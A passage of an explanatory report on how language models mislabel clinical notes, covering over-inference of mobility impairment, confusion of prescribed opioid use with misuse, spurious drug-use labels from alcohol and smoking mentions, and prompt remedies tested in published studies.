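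With definitions but no examples in the prompt, the model's average precision in finding mentions of mobility was 0.53 and 0.50 at the two therapy sites and 0.38 in the general notes. For walking in the general notes, it found every real mention but added almost four false ones for each real one. After the team wrote rules based on the model's mistakes, such as an instruction to ignore exercise plans, average precision in the general notes rose to 0.54, while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Llama 3 is now an old model, so newer ones may have quite different error rates.

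The study also reports an F1 of 0.815 for telling impaired from unimpaired mobility, but that score leaves out much of the over-inference because the team calculated it only on sections that actually mentioned the kind of mobility in question. If the model wrongly inferred an impairment from hand pain in a section with no such mention, the error couldn't lower the score.

Liu, Garg and colleagues then counted reasonable inferences as correct, which raised the F1 for finding mentions from 0.695 to 0.890. If they changed only false positives, the published precision and recall imply that they accepted more than nine in ten of them. Such a lenient score would be of little use for measuring how often a model over-infers. The abstract gives only the lenient results at the patient level, which are higher still, at 0.962 for finding mentions and 0.948 for classifying impairment.

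The annotators' distinction was hard to apply. In their codebook, "lower back pain with movement" counts as a description of general mobility, and in the paper, "patient returned fully to yoga" counts as a sign of impairment. Both labels require the kind of assumption that was counted as an error when the model made it.

In a follow-up, *Mobility Functional Status Identification Leveraging Large Language Models in Hospitalized Adults*, the same group (Jia, St.Sauver and colleagues) added a "possible impairment" label and applied it to 1,104 notes from 152 hospital patients aged 65 and over. According to the model, 76.5% of those who went on to a skilled nursing facility had two or more impairments, while most of those who went home had one or none. This suggests that the labels are informative, but it doesn't show that each one is right. Pain and dizziness also make it harder to go home,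 so a model that mistook them for impairments could produce the same pattern.

#### Missed limits

Models can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a physical limit that a patient's device indicates. In *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability*, Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025) gave GPT models the notes of people with rare genetic conditions or cerebral palsy and asked, "Can the individual walk without aid?" At first the model counted people who walked with assistance as able to walk. The team had to add a sentence to the prompt saying that someone with a walking aid shouldn't count.

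Kaster and colleagues also compared prompts with and without "unknown" as a permitted answer, checking the results against standard assessments of the patients. In the genetic group, GPT-4 Turbo's weighted F1 for walking was 0.95 with the option and 0.81 without it. Many notes don't discuss walking, so a model that must answer yes or no has to guess. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* (2026) describes a prototype for German nursing homes that likewise lets Llama 3.1 answer "no indication" when it looks for signs of limited mobility.

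*MedError* (2025) is the largest collection of errors in this area. Liu, Fu and colleagues ran four older extraction systems, built at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Kentucky, on 4,237 notes from hospitals and clinics in Texas. Two of the systems used hand-written rules and two used smaller language models. The tasks covered delirium, falls, social circumstances and functional status, meaning how well a patient manages everyday activities. The systems made 1,187 distinct errors, including 707 false labels and 480 missed ones.

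The three most frequent classes of error were negation, exclusion and "implied inference", which includes cases where a system failed to make an inference the annotators expected. When the systems looked for patients who need help with transferring, such as getting from a bed to a chair, they missed far more cases than they labeled falsely, mostly because the notes only implied the need. For falls, the systems produced a wide range of false labels, largely because "fall" has several meanings. Forbidding all inference would therefore remove some false labels but miss many patients who need help. The collection can't show how common either error is with current models, because the systems were older and the published counts don't include a total number of labels.

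Liu, Fu and colleagues used large language models to sort the errors by cause. GPT-4o did best overall, with an F1 of 0.51 across 26 classes and 0.64 when the team reduced them to 15. Even trained annotators reached an agreement of only 0.60 in the first round and 0.68 in the second, so a hospital that wants to know why its system mislabels patients will need people to read the errors.

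## Telling prescribed use from misuse

A prescription doesn't show whether or how the patient took the drug. A codebook for labeling opioid use has to separate prescribed use, physical dependence, misuse and opioid use disorder, though a patient can fit several of these categories at once. In published tests, models do much worse at telling these categories apart than at recognizing heroin or cocaine use.

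### Use, dependence, misuse and disorder

In prescribed use, the patient takes the drug as the clinician directed. Physical dependence is the body's adaptation to the drug. A physically dependent patient may need a higher dose for the same relief (tolerance) or feel ill when a dose is late (withdrawal). Anyone who takes opioids daily for long enough can become physically dependent, including people who never exceed the dose on the label.

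Misuse depends on what the patient does with the drug. *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Shahid, Parde and colleagues, 2024) defines opioid misuse as taking an opioid in a way other than prescribed or using an illicit one. Someone who takes a sister's leftover codeine for a toothache has misused an opioid, but one such episode falls far short of an opioid use disorder.

Opioid use disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis. Its criteria come from the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, and CDC's *Opioid Use Disorder* gives them in plain language. The patient must meet at least two of 11 criteria within a year:

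- Control: taking more opioids or taking them for longer than intended, wanting or trying to cut down without success, spending excessive time on obtaining, using or recovering from them, and craving them.
- Daily life: failing at work, school or home, continuing despite social problems, and dropping out of activities.
- Risk: using opioids in dangerous situations, and continuing despite physical or psychological problems.
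- Adaptation: tolerance, and withdrawal.

Opioid use disorder is mild if a patient meets two or three criteria, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. But tolerance and withdrawal don't count for people who take opioids "solely under appropriate medical supervision".

That exception can change a patient's label. Suppose a man with cancer has taken morphine exactly as directed for a year. He now needs a higher dose than he did at first, and he sweats and shakes if he misses one. A model that counted criteria without applying the exception would find two and return "opioid use disorder, mild", but under the DSM-5 rule he meets none. If he also took tablets from a friend, he would no longer be taking opioids solely under medical supervision, and both criteria could count.

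Few notes contain enough detail to check each diagnostic criterion for a use disorder. A model should therefore return a use disorder only if a clinician has diagnosed one or the note describes how the patient meets the criteria. Otherwise, it should leave the field at "not stated".

### The codes, and the word "dependence"

ICD-10-CM, the US version of the International Classification of Diseases, keeps long-term treatment with opioids apart from opioid disorders. The code for treatment is Z79.891, and the disorders are in the F11 group:

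| Code | Official wording | Examples of what belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Z79.891 | Long term (current) use of opiate analgesic | methadone for pain |
| F11.1- | Opioid abuse | mild opioid use disorder (F11.10) |
| F11.2- | Opioid dependence | moderate or severe opioid use disorder (F11.20); methadone for heroin addiction |
| F11.9- | Opioid use, unspecified | methadone use with no further detail |

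The methadone entries come from AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Long term (current) use of opiate analgesic Z79.891*, a reference page for medical coders. The severity levels appear in a code list from the Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium (ANTHC, 2015). ICD10Check, a code lookup site, shows the same match for F11.20 in the 2026 code set.

Elite Learning, which sells courses to physicians, explains in its *Rhode Island Physician Ebook Continuing Education* that "dependence" has two meanings. In pharmacology it means tolerance and withdrawal, while in psychiatry it has meant compulsive use, an inability to cut down and a high risk of relapse. The DSM replaced "opioid dependence" with "opioid use disorder", but clinicians still use the old term, and ICD-10-CM still has it as a heading.

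A doctor who writes "opioid dependence" about a pain patient may only want to warn colleagues not to stop the drug suddenly. If the doctor then chooses the obvious matching diagnosis code, F11.20, the record shows a moderate or severe use disorder. A language model cannot determine from the phrase on a problem list which meaning the doctor intended.

Research teams have treated the phrase "opioid dependence" in opposite ways. Molina, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder*, excluded opioid dependence from their definition of the disorder and counted it as an error when GPT-4.1 treated the phrase on a problem list as a use disorder. Lyu, Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Guided Large Language Model Solution for Opioid Use Disorder Computable Phenotyping*, used a final prompt that lists opioid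 dependence as evidence of *confirmed misuse*. Software had rewritten that prompt several times and kept the highest-scoring version. The wording may well have helped among their patients, who all had some opioid-related entry in their records, but it would be a poor rule for a pain clinic.

Lists of codes can also mix prescribed use with misuse. The CDC publishes one for software based on its opioid prescribing guideline. Under the heading of opioid misuse disorders, it includes opioid withdrawal and the whole F11 group. That group contains "opioid use, unspecified", which AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Opioid use, unspecified, in remission F11.91* shows as separate from abuse and dependence. Anyone who uses such a list as a reference standard for misuse will score a model against some labels that don't mean misuse.

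### Drugs with more than one purpose

Doctors prescribe methadone and buprenorphine for both pain and opioid use disorder, so a reader can't tell from the drug's name alone whether a patient has the disorder. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a rule-based alert in the emergency department fires if a patient has an active prescription for either drug. Molina and colleagues found that the alert's false positives included people who took the drugs for chronic pain.

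The rest of the note often shows why a drug was prescribed. A buprenorphine skin patch is normally for pain, while Suboxone, which combines buprenorphine with naloxone, is normally for opioid use disorder. But a patch doesn't rule out the disorder. One of the UCSF physicians who reviewed charts by hand missed it in a patient who wore a patch for chronic pain and had also tested positive for fentanyl several times.

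Treatment for a substance use disorder isn't misuse. According to BCCSU, an addiction research center in British Columbia, the DSM-5-TR (the current revision of the psychiatric diagnostic manual) adds "on maintenance therapy" to the diagnosis of some patients who take prescribed methadone or buprenorphine. These patients no longer meet the criteria for the disorder, apart from tolerance or withdrawal. A correct record for such a patient has "opioid use disorder: yes, in treatment" and "current misuse: none". A single "substance abuse" field gives a patient who has been stable for years the same label as someone who injected heroin yesterday.

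Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam and lorazepam, raise the same difficulty as opioids. Doctors prescribe them for anxiety, insomnia and seizures, but people also buy them on the street, and regular use can cause physical dependence even when taken as prescribed. A codebook should apply the same rules to both drug classes.

### The Sydney discharge summaries

The clearest measurement of the error comes from St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) used one discharge summary from each of 859 patients of the infectious diseases service, from 2018 to 2022. The summaries averaged 300 words. Injecting drugs can cause infections of the skin, blood and heart valves, so hospitals want to know which of these patients inject, but there is no diagnosis code for it.

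One author, a physician, read all 859 summaries and marked whether each patient injected drugs, whether the injecting was current, which drugs they used, and whether they received methadone or buprenorphine for opioid use disorder. The team then gave the same task to eight open models, which ran inside the hospital's firewall with no extra training. Each answer was true or false, so the models had no separate category for opioids taken as prescribed.

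Llama 3.3, a Meta model from December 2024, had the highest average F1 score, 0.845, weighted by how common each label was. Three models with a similar design and extra medical training scored lower. The weakest model, hippomistral, scored 0.230.

Llama 3.3 was nearly perfect on drugs that doctors don't prescribe. Its F1 was 0.973 for heroin and 0.992 for methamphetamine. The counts below follow from the published rates:

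| Label | True cases | Cases found | False labels | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting drug use | 149 | 122 | 1 | 0.992 |
| Methamphetamine | 61 | 60 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Misused prescription opioids | 14 | 11 | 30 | 0.268 |
| Misused benzodiazepines | about 21 | 20 | 25 | 0.444 |
| Methadone treatment | 88 | 88 | 7 | 0.926 |
| Buprenorphine treatment | 15 | 15 | 6 | 0.714 |

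Llama 3.3 labeled 41 patients as misusing prescription opioids, and 30 of those labels were false. In 27 of the 30, the summary mentioned an opioid for pain. GPT-4 made the same mistake with the veteran's back-pain prescription in the Synth-SBDH study, but Llama's errors involved real patients. Similarly, 24 of the 25 false labels for benzodiazepines came from prescribed or past use with no sign that it was illicit.

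The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 true cases. The confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from 0.133 to 0.415, so even at the upper end, more than half of the positive labels would be false.

Llama 3.3's accuracy of 96.2% and specificity of 96.4% for prescription opioids obscure this problem, because most of the 845 patients without misuse were easy to classify. A more useful measure would be the share of patients with a prescribed opioid in their summary whom the model labeled as misusing it, but the study doesn't report how many patients had one. If 200 did, the 27 errors would amount to about one in seven.

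The reference standard also has a weakness. The same physician made the original annotations and judged the errors, and he rechecked only the summaries where he and the model disagreed. If both had misread a summary the same way, the label would have counted as correct. This is unlikely to explain the 27 errors involving pain prescriptions, because he checked those cases twice.

#### Compared with diagnosis codes

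Diagnosis codes did even worse. The F11 group and the codes for poisoning by prescription opioids flagged 129 patients for prescription opioid misuse. Only 10 of them were among the 14 patients who misused these drugs, for a positive predictive value of 0.078. The codes found none of the 61 methamphetamine users. The best combination of codes for injecting drug use found under a third of the people who injected drugs, while Llama 3.3 found 82%.

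A hospital that now relies on codes would therefore get fewer false labels if it used the model. But the paper also says that only two cases had a code for a substance use disorder, which is hard to reconcile with those counts, so the results for the codes are less certain than those for the model.

#### Age, sex and Aboriginality

Goodman-Meza and colleagues checked whether Llama 3.3 worked equally well for different groups, but only for the injecting label. Sensitivity varied most by age. Among people who injected drugs, the model found 88% of those under 52 (107 of 121) but only 54% of older patients (15 of 28). Sensitivity was 85% for women and 80% for men. It was 89% for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 80% for non-Indigenous patients.

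The paper misreads one of its fairness measures. It reports that the model gave the injecting label to a smaller share of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients than of others, but the figures in its table match the share of patients who did *not* get the label. The other rates imply that Llama 3.3 labeled 32 of 76 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients (42%) and 91 of 779 non-Indigenous patients (12%), close to the physician's 46% and 15%.

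The subgroup results can't show which groups receive more false labels, because the injecting label had only one false positive in the study, for a patient who was Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The 30 false labels for prescription opioids would be a better test, but the study doesn't break them down by group.

### Prescribed and nonprescribed fentanyl

Fentanyl is a common hospital anesthetic and pain drug, and also the main cause of overdose deaths in the United States. In *Natural Language Processing Identification of Nonprescribed Fentanyl Use in Electronic Health Records* (2026), Trujeque's team tried to tell prescribed from nonprescribed fentanyl use in Veterans Health Administration notes. Unlike the Sydney team, they gave prescribed use its own label.

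Software pulled 7,389 snippets of 250 characters around the word "fentanyl" or a slang term. At least three physicians read each snippet and sorted it into one of three classes. About 40% described prescribed use, such as sedation during a procedure or a pain patch, and fewer than 10% described nonprescribed use. The remaining half were classed as "other", which covered allergies, drug tests, a relative's use, education leaflets, and "the blues" meaning low mood. When the physicians couldn't agree, they preferred missing a case to creating a false one.

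The team trained four models on these labels. Results for nonprescribed use were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Even the plain statistical model, which ranked last, had far better precision than Llama 3.3 had on prescription opioids in Sydney. Training on thousands of labeled examples surely helped, and perhaps the separate class for prescribed use did too. But prescribed use is also easier to recognize with fentanyl. Trujeque and the other physicians noticed that notes usually give a dose for prescribed fentanyl and list it with other medicines. With oxycodone, though, a patient who takes the prescribed dose and one who takes double can have identical entries in their medication lists.

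The nonprescribed class covered only fentanyl that a patient obtained without a prescription. The physicians put unspecified "misuse" under "other", so the models learned to recognize where the drug came from and weren't trained to detect a patient wearing two patches instead of the prescribed one.

Some correct labels in the study depend on inference. One snippet records that the patient denies illicit drug use and prescription misuse, and then that he last used fentanyl about 24 hours before starting Suboxone. The snippet never calls the fentanyl illicit, but a physician infers misuse because Suboxone is used to treat opioid use disorder. A model instructed to accept only explicitly stated misuse would probably miss this case.

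As a further check, the team ran Bio-ClinicalBERT on notes from January 2025 to June 2026, leaving out every patient from the original data, and reviewed 200 people whom the model had labeled as nonprescribed users. The label was right for 158 of them (79%) and wrong for 42. That is close to the earlier result and more convincing, because the team hadn't selected these notes to contain extra cases. The team reviewed only labeled patients, so it couldn't tell how many users the model missed.

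The share of fentanyl mentions that describe nonprescribed use would differ from ward to ward. In visits linked to a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, 23% of the fentanyl snippets described nonprescribed use. Around common procedures, 7 of 1,265 did (0.6%). If a model mislabeled 1% of the other 1,258 as nonprescribed use, it would produce about 13 false labels, compared with 7 real mentions.

F1 for nonprescribed use was lower among Hispanic patients than among other patients (0.71 vs. 0.82) and slightly lower among women than among men (0.76 vs. 0.80). Both groups were small, and the intervals are too wide to tell whether the gaps are real.

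### Tests of stronger models

A model's general ability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*, tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on single sentences from Boston hospital notes. Prescription opioid misuse was the hardest category for those two and for the leading open models. GPT-4o scored 0.988 for cocaine and 0.690 for prescription opioids.

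Even 0.690 overstates how well GPT-4o detected misuse. Models that detected almost no opioid misuse still scored about 0.495, which suggests that the reported score is the average of the F1 for "misuse" and the F1 for "no misuse". If so, GPT-4o's F1 for "misuse" alone was roughly 0.4, about the same as Llama 3.3's in Sydney.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 804 labeled sentences then raised the score to 0.815. In the test set, that model still labeled prescription opioid use as illicit without evidence 103 times. The set had only 122 sentences with real misuse, so even if the model found all of them, at most 54% of its misuse labels were correct. The format may be part of the cause, since a 17-word sentence often leaves out why a patient takes a drug.

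Molina and colleagues got a much better result from GPT-4.1, which read all the notes from an emergency visit and answered whether the patient had opioid use disorder. They compared its answers with two physicians' review of the full charts for 302 visits. Its estimated positive predictive value was 0.92, against 0.58 for the hospital's rule-based alert. Sensitivity was about the same, at 0.81 and 0.84 respectively. They suggest having the alert screen visits first, then using the language model to remove its false positives.

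The 0.92 estimate is less certain than it looks. The sample contained 201 visits that had set off the alert and 101 that hadn't, and each of the 101 represents about 645 visits in the hospital's records. The published rates imply that all nine of GPT-4.1's false labels were among the 201. A single false label among the 101 would have lowered the estimate to about 0.78.

At University of Florida Health, Lyu and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the same basic question and got a positive predictive value of 0.415. The model falsely labeled about 74 of the 185 patients who did not have the disorder. The most likely reason for the gap is the choice of patients. Everyone in the Florida group had a sign of opioid exposure, such as a prescription, a laboratory result or an overdose code, and the model read notes that mentioned opioids. Most people in an emergency department take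 no opioids, so a model has fewer chances to make this mistake. Patients in a pain clinic or surgical ward would be more like the Florida group.

The Florida team then had the model answer 18 narrower questions, such as whether the notes contained confirmed misuse, suspected misuse or treatment for use disorder, and give a quotation with each answer. A simple statistical model, fitted to the physicians' labels, combined the answers. This cut the false labels to about 26 and raised the positive predictive value to 0.700. Rewording the prompt automatically raised it to 0.715, which still left about three in ten positive labels wrong.

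Physicians also find it hard to tell prescribed use from misuse. The two who reviewed the Florida charts gave the same answer for 31 of the first 40 patients, counting "unknown" as an answer. For 47 of the 300 patients, the charts didn't allow a definite yes or no. Lyu and colleagues left those patients out of the test, so the scores describe the clearer cases, but a hospital would have to label everyone.

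GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, seems to be the newest proprietary model tested on telling prescribed use from misuse in clinical notes. No published test of the frontier models of late 2026 has turned up. The closest test used social media posts. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter and Samori, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether words such as "smack" referred to opioids, and concluded that such models can identify the relevant posts. Identifying posts about opioids is a different task from determining whether the writer had a prescription. Research on clinical text also moves slowly. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, a February 2026 review of 47 studies, found mostly retrospective work from US health systems.

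### Confirmed and suspected misuse

Notes often record a suspicion of misuse, and an older dataset, *ODD* (Kwon, Wang and colleagues, 2023), usefully separates suggested from confirmed behavior. Experts annotated 750 hospital notes for "aberrant behavior", meaning behavior that may point to misuse of prescribed opioids. A patient who admits sharing Percocet, a brand of oxycodone, with his wife and running out early is classed as showing confirmed aberrant behavior, while one who insists that only a particular drug will work is classed as showing suggested aberrant behavior.

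The second patient may be misusing the drug, or may know from experience which one relieves the pain. The experts found 115 confirmed and 47 suggested instances. The better of two small language models reached an F1 of 78 out of 100 on the confirmed class but only 44 on the suggested one. The dataset's class "diagnosed opioid dependency" is still misleading, because it includes anyone with chronic opioid use. The example given is a patient in severe pain who has taken an opioid for some time.

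If a reference standard doesn't separate suspected from confirmed misuse, it records suspicion as fact. When Shahid and colleagues built their models for a Chicago emergency department in 2024, annotators marked a visit as "probable" misuse if a clinician had mentioned drug-seeking behavior, or if the patient took a prescribed opioid and misused another drug, such as cocaine. The team then merged "probable" with "definite". A patient whom one doctor had called drug-seeking would therefore count as a true case, and a model that repeated the doctor's suspicion would be marked correct.

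Laboratory results can also mislead. In two of the false positives that Molina and colleagues describe, one from the rule-based alert and one from a physician, the patient's urine tested positive for fentanyl, but there was no evidence that the patient had meant to take an opioid. Dealers sometimes sell stimulants that contain fentanyl, so a patient may take it unknowingly. Because the test shows only exposure, a codebook can record the result as exposure rather than as misuse.

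### Six phrases and their labels

The invented phrases below show how a codebook with four separate fields would work. Physical dependence requires a mention of tolerance or withdrawal, and misuse requires a description of how the patient took the drug. "Not stated" means the note doesn't give enough information to decide, while "unclear" means a person should look at the rest of the chart or ask the patient.

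| Text in the note | Prescribed use | Physical dependence | Misuse | Use disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Methadone 10 mg three times a day for nerve pain, takes as prescribed" | yes | not stated | no | not stated |
| "Withdrawal symptoms if her morphine is late; never exceeds the dose" | yes | yes | no | not stated |
| "Opioid dependence" (problem list, no details) | not stated | unclear | not stated | unclear |
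| "On Suboxone for opioid use disorder, no other opioids for two years" | yes | not stated | none current | yes, in treatment |
| "Out of oxycodone a week early, asks for a refill" | yes | not stated | unclear | not stated |
| "Takes her husband's diazepam to sleep" | no | not stated | yes, benzodiazepine | not stated |

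## Why models go beyond the note, and which instructions reduce it

A model can attach an unsupported label for at least five reasons. The codebook may encourage inference, the output format may lack a "not stated" option, or the model may have learned to associate two topics. The model may infer a diagnosis from a drug, or fill in a fact that the note leaves out. These causes often overlap, but they need different remedies. For example, adding a "not stated" option helps little if the codebook counts any use of a walker as a disability.

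### A codebook that invites inference

If a label looks wrong but follows from the written definition, the problem is in the codebook, as with the broad Synth-SBDH definitions of disability and substance abuse. A project can check for this by giving the definition and a few disputed notes to someone who didn't help write the definition. If that person applies it literally and reaches the same label as the model, switching models probably won't help.

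Vague wording in the prompt has a similar effect. The prompt in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) accepts a diagnosis that the notes state or "very clearly" imply, which leaves the threshold for "clearly" up to the model. The wording suits the prompt's purpose of finding passages and medications that could reveal a patient's diagnosis, but it would be risky for a label that clinicians will read.

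*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference differs from fabrication, and that strict tests of factual grounding ignore the inferences clinicians routinely make. A codebook can list the inferences it accepts, such as treating a patient's own power wheelchair as evidence of difficulty walking.

### Answers with no place for "not stated"

A model that can answer only "true" or "false" has to choose one even when the note doesn't give the answer. In the Sydney study, "current injecting" meant within the last 30 days, and many summaries didn't cover that period. Llama 3.3 wrongly labelled 71 summaries as showing current injecting, and Goodman-Meza and colleagues found no explicit mention of current use in any of them.

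"False" would have been correct in all 71 cases, so the answer format didn't force the error. But it gave the model no way to distinguish "no longer injects" from "the summary doesn't mention when". If incorrect labels cluster in notes that don't address the question, that suggests the lack of a "not stated" option is the cause. A project can confirm this by running the same notes with and without that option, as Kaster and colleagues did for walking ability.

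### Drug use inferred from alcohol and tobacco

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models infer drug use from other habits. They used social history sections from MIMIC-III in which annotators had marked each patient's use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The model first had to find the words about drug use, then classify the use as current, past or none. In a synthetic example from the paper, the patient drinks occasionally and denies illicit drugs, so the correct answer for drugs is "none".

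The team measured the false positive rate, counting any report of current or past drug use as an error if the note documented none. With no examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, had a rate of 66.21% on notes that documented alcohol use and 28.83% on notes that didn't. For smoking, the rates were 61.11% and 29.76%.

These comparisons understate the effect, because many of the notes without alcohol use documented smoking, and vice versa. The published percentages fit a set of 367 notes, which makes it possible to work out the rates for four separate groups:

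| The note documents | Notes | False drug labels | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither alcohol use nor smoking | 146 | 28 | 19% |
| smoking only | 76 | 36 | 47% |
| alcohol use only | 59 | 33 | 56% |
| both | 86 | 63 | 73% |

To test whether the words caused the errors, the team deleted the alcohol mentions and ran the notes again. The rate of false labels on the alcohol notes fell only to 55.17%, with 80 false labels instead of 96. Deleting the smoking mentions lowered the rate on the smoking notes from 61.11% to 56.79%.

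Alcohol mentions therefore explain some of the errors, but not most of them. Smoking mentions may explain others, since more than half of the patients who drank also smoked, and the team deleted only one topic at a time. The deletions may also have damaged the text. When the prompt included three examples, deleting alcohol mentions raised the false positive rate from 11.71% to 16.22% in notes that documented no alcohol use.

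A hospital can run a similar test on its own system by changing a detail that should be irrelevant and checking whether the label changes. Reading the model's explanation is a weaker check, as Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, a study of two small Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable topics. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

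Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened that feature artificially and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The corresponding feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason. The intervention was extreme, however, and removing the race features barely changed the answers in more realistic tasks with clinical notes. The experiment shows that the association exists but doesn't measure how often it produces a false label in ordinary use.

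#### Examples, warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Sakib and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the false labels. The table gives false positive rates for notes without documented drug use:

| Model and method | Alcohol use | No alcohol use | Smoking | No smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 66.21% | 28.83% | 61.11% | 29.76% |
| with three examples | 48.28% | 11.71% | 36.42% | 18.05% |
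| with up to eight examples | 45.52% | 10.81% | 30.25% | 20.00% |
| with warnings | 40.69% | 5.41% | 29.63% | 11.22% |
| with three examples and step-by-step reasoning | 33.79% | 6.76% | 25.93% | 10.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 73.10% | 37.39% | 74.07% | 33.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 32.41% | 12.16% | 36.42% | 7.32% |

The step-by-step prompt told the model to read the note, identify the relevant information, consider the examples, explain its reasoning and then answer. It built on the three-example prompt, so the reasoning steps account only for the drop from 48.28% to 33.79% on the alcohol notes, and the examples account for the rest of the reduction.

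The warnings told the model to judge each habit separately, extract only what the note stated explicitly and answer "none" if the note didn't mention something. They worked well for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-72B, an Alibaba model. Qwen's rate on the alcohol notes fell from 62.76% to 34.38%, but the rate for Llama3-Med42-70B, which had extra medical training, fell only from 66.90% to 62.76%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a warning tested on one model will work on another.

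None of these methods removed the association between alcohol use and false labels. Step-by-step reasoning cut Llama-3.1-70B's false labels by about three quarters on notes without alcohol use but only by half on notes with it. As a result, the false positive rate on the alcohol notes rose from just over twice the rate on the others to five times. Fine-tuning (further training on labeled notes) more than halved the smaller model's false positive rate on the alcohol notes but still left it at nearly one in three.

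Sakib and colleagues reported only false positive rates, so any increase in missed cases is unknown. A model that answered "none" for every patient would have a false positive rate of zero and miss every drug user. Some of the improvement could have come from answering "none" more often overall, including for patients whose notes documented drug use.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real clinical text. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 82 of the models scored lower overall. Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.0 points on a 100-point scale. Stronger models generally lost less, and longer reasoning was associated with larger losses. Experts who reviewed the errors also found that models had treated some past conditions as current.

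Both results can be right, because step-by-step reasoning could reduce false drug labels and still make a model worse at extraction overall. Wu and colleagues gave the models no examples and used scores that penalize missed findings as well as false ones. Step-by-step reasoning is worth trying for a sensitive label, but only if evaluators also count the true cases it causes the model to miss.

#### Men and women

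Llama-3.1-70B falsely labeled men as misusing drugs more often than it did women. Without examples, its false-label rate on the alcohol notes was 71.15% for men and 53.66% for women, and on the smoking notes it was 66.67% for men and 50.88% for women. Three examples lowered the rates on the alcohol notes to 52.88% for men and 36.59% for women, but the gap stayed about the same. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of similar size.

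Qwen-72B reversed the gap on the alcohol notes, with a rate of 68.29% for women and 60.58% for men, but men again had the higher rate on the smoking notes. The alcohol result doesn't fit Sakib and colleagues' description of the disparity as persisting across model architectures.

The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 41 women and 104 men whose notes described alcohol use, so Llama's gap has borderline statistical significance and Qwen's could easily be due to chance. On notes without alcohol use, Llama-3.1-70B's rates for women and men were almost identical, at 29.13% and 28.42%. The men's notes may also have described heavier drinking or differed in other ways. Changing only the patient's sex in otherwise identical notes would show whether it affected the model's answers.

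### Reasoning from a drug to a diagnosis

When a model has to quote its evidence, it is easy to see when it has inferred a condition from a drug, because the quotation mentions only the drug. Llama 3.3 made this kind of error in Sydney when it labeled patients who took opioids for pain as misusing them.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, made only a few such inferences. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, gave it 100 neurology notes from a Chicago hospital. For each note, the model marked 17 symptoms and signs as present or absent and quoted its evidence. A senior neurologist and a pre-medical student labeled the same notes, and the neurologist settled their disagreements.

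GPT-5.2 gave 345 positive labels, and 83 of them conflicted with the reference standard. The team reviewed those 83 and sorted them by cause:

| Result of the review | Labels | Example of evidence and label |
|---|---|---|
| Probably valid | 45 | "Spastic paraparesis": weakness, spasticity |
| Negation or resolved symptom | 16 | "No ataxia": ataxia |
| Weak inference | 12 | "On waiting list for therapist": psychiatric symptoms |
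| Past condition treated as current | 6 | "Depression in past": psychiatric symptoms |
| Inference from medication | 4 | "Baclofen prescribed": spasticity |

If the 45 labels are valid, GPT-5.2's precision rises from 76% to 89%. The team kept the original scores because the review was exploratory. The reviewers could also see the quotation the model had chosen, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They didn't review the 22 labels the model had missed, since those had no quotation.

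Medication and weak inferences together made up 16 of the 345 labels, or about 5%. Some of these labels may be true. Doctors often prescribe the muscle relaxant baclofen for spasticity in multiple sclerosis, so many patients who take it do have spasticity. But in the four baclofen cases, the reviewers found no evidence other than the prescription. Inferring a condition from a prescription is less reliable for opioids, because far more people take them for pain than for opioid use disorder.

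Hier and colleagues propose a rule that forbids inferring a symptom from medication alone, but they haven't tested it. When they compared long and short sets of rules on ten notes, precision was 0.612 with both. Ten notes are too few to show whether longer sets of rules improve precision, but the result is a reason to test a new rule before relying on it.

### Filling in missing facts

Sometimes a record contains only some of the facts that a label requires. For example, a diagnosis of opioid use disorder requires at least two criteria, so if a note describes only one and the model still returns "yes", the model has filled in the second.

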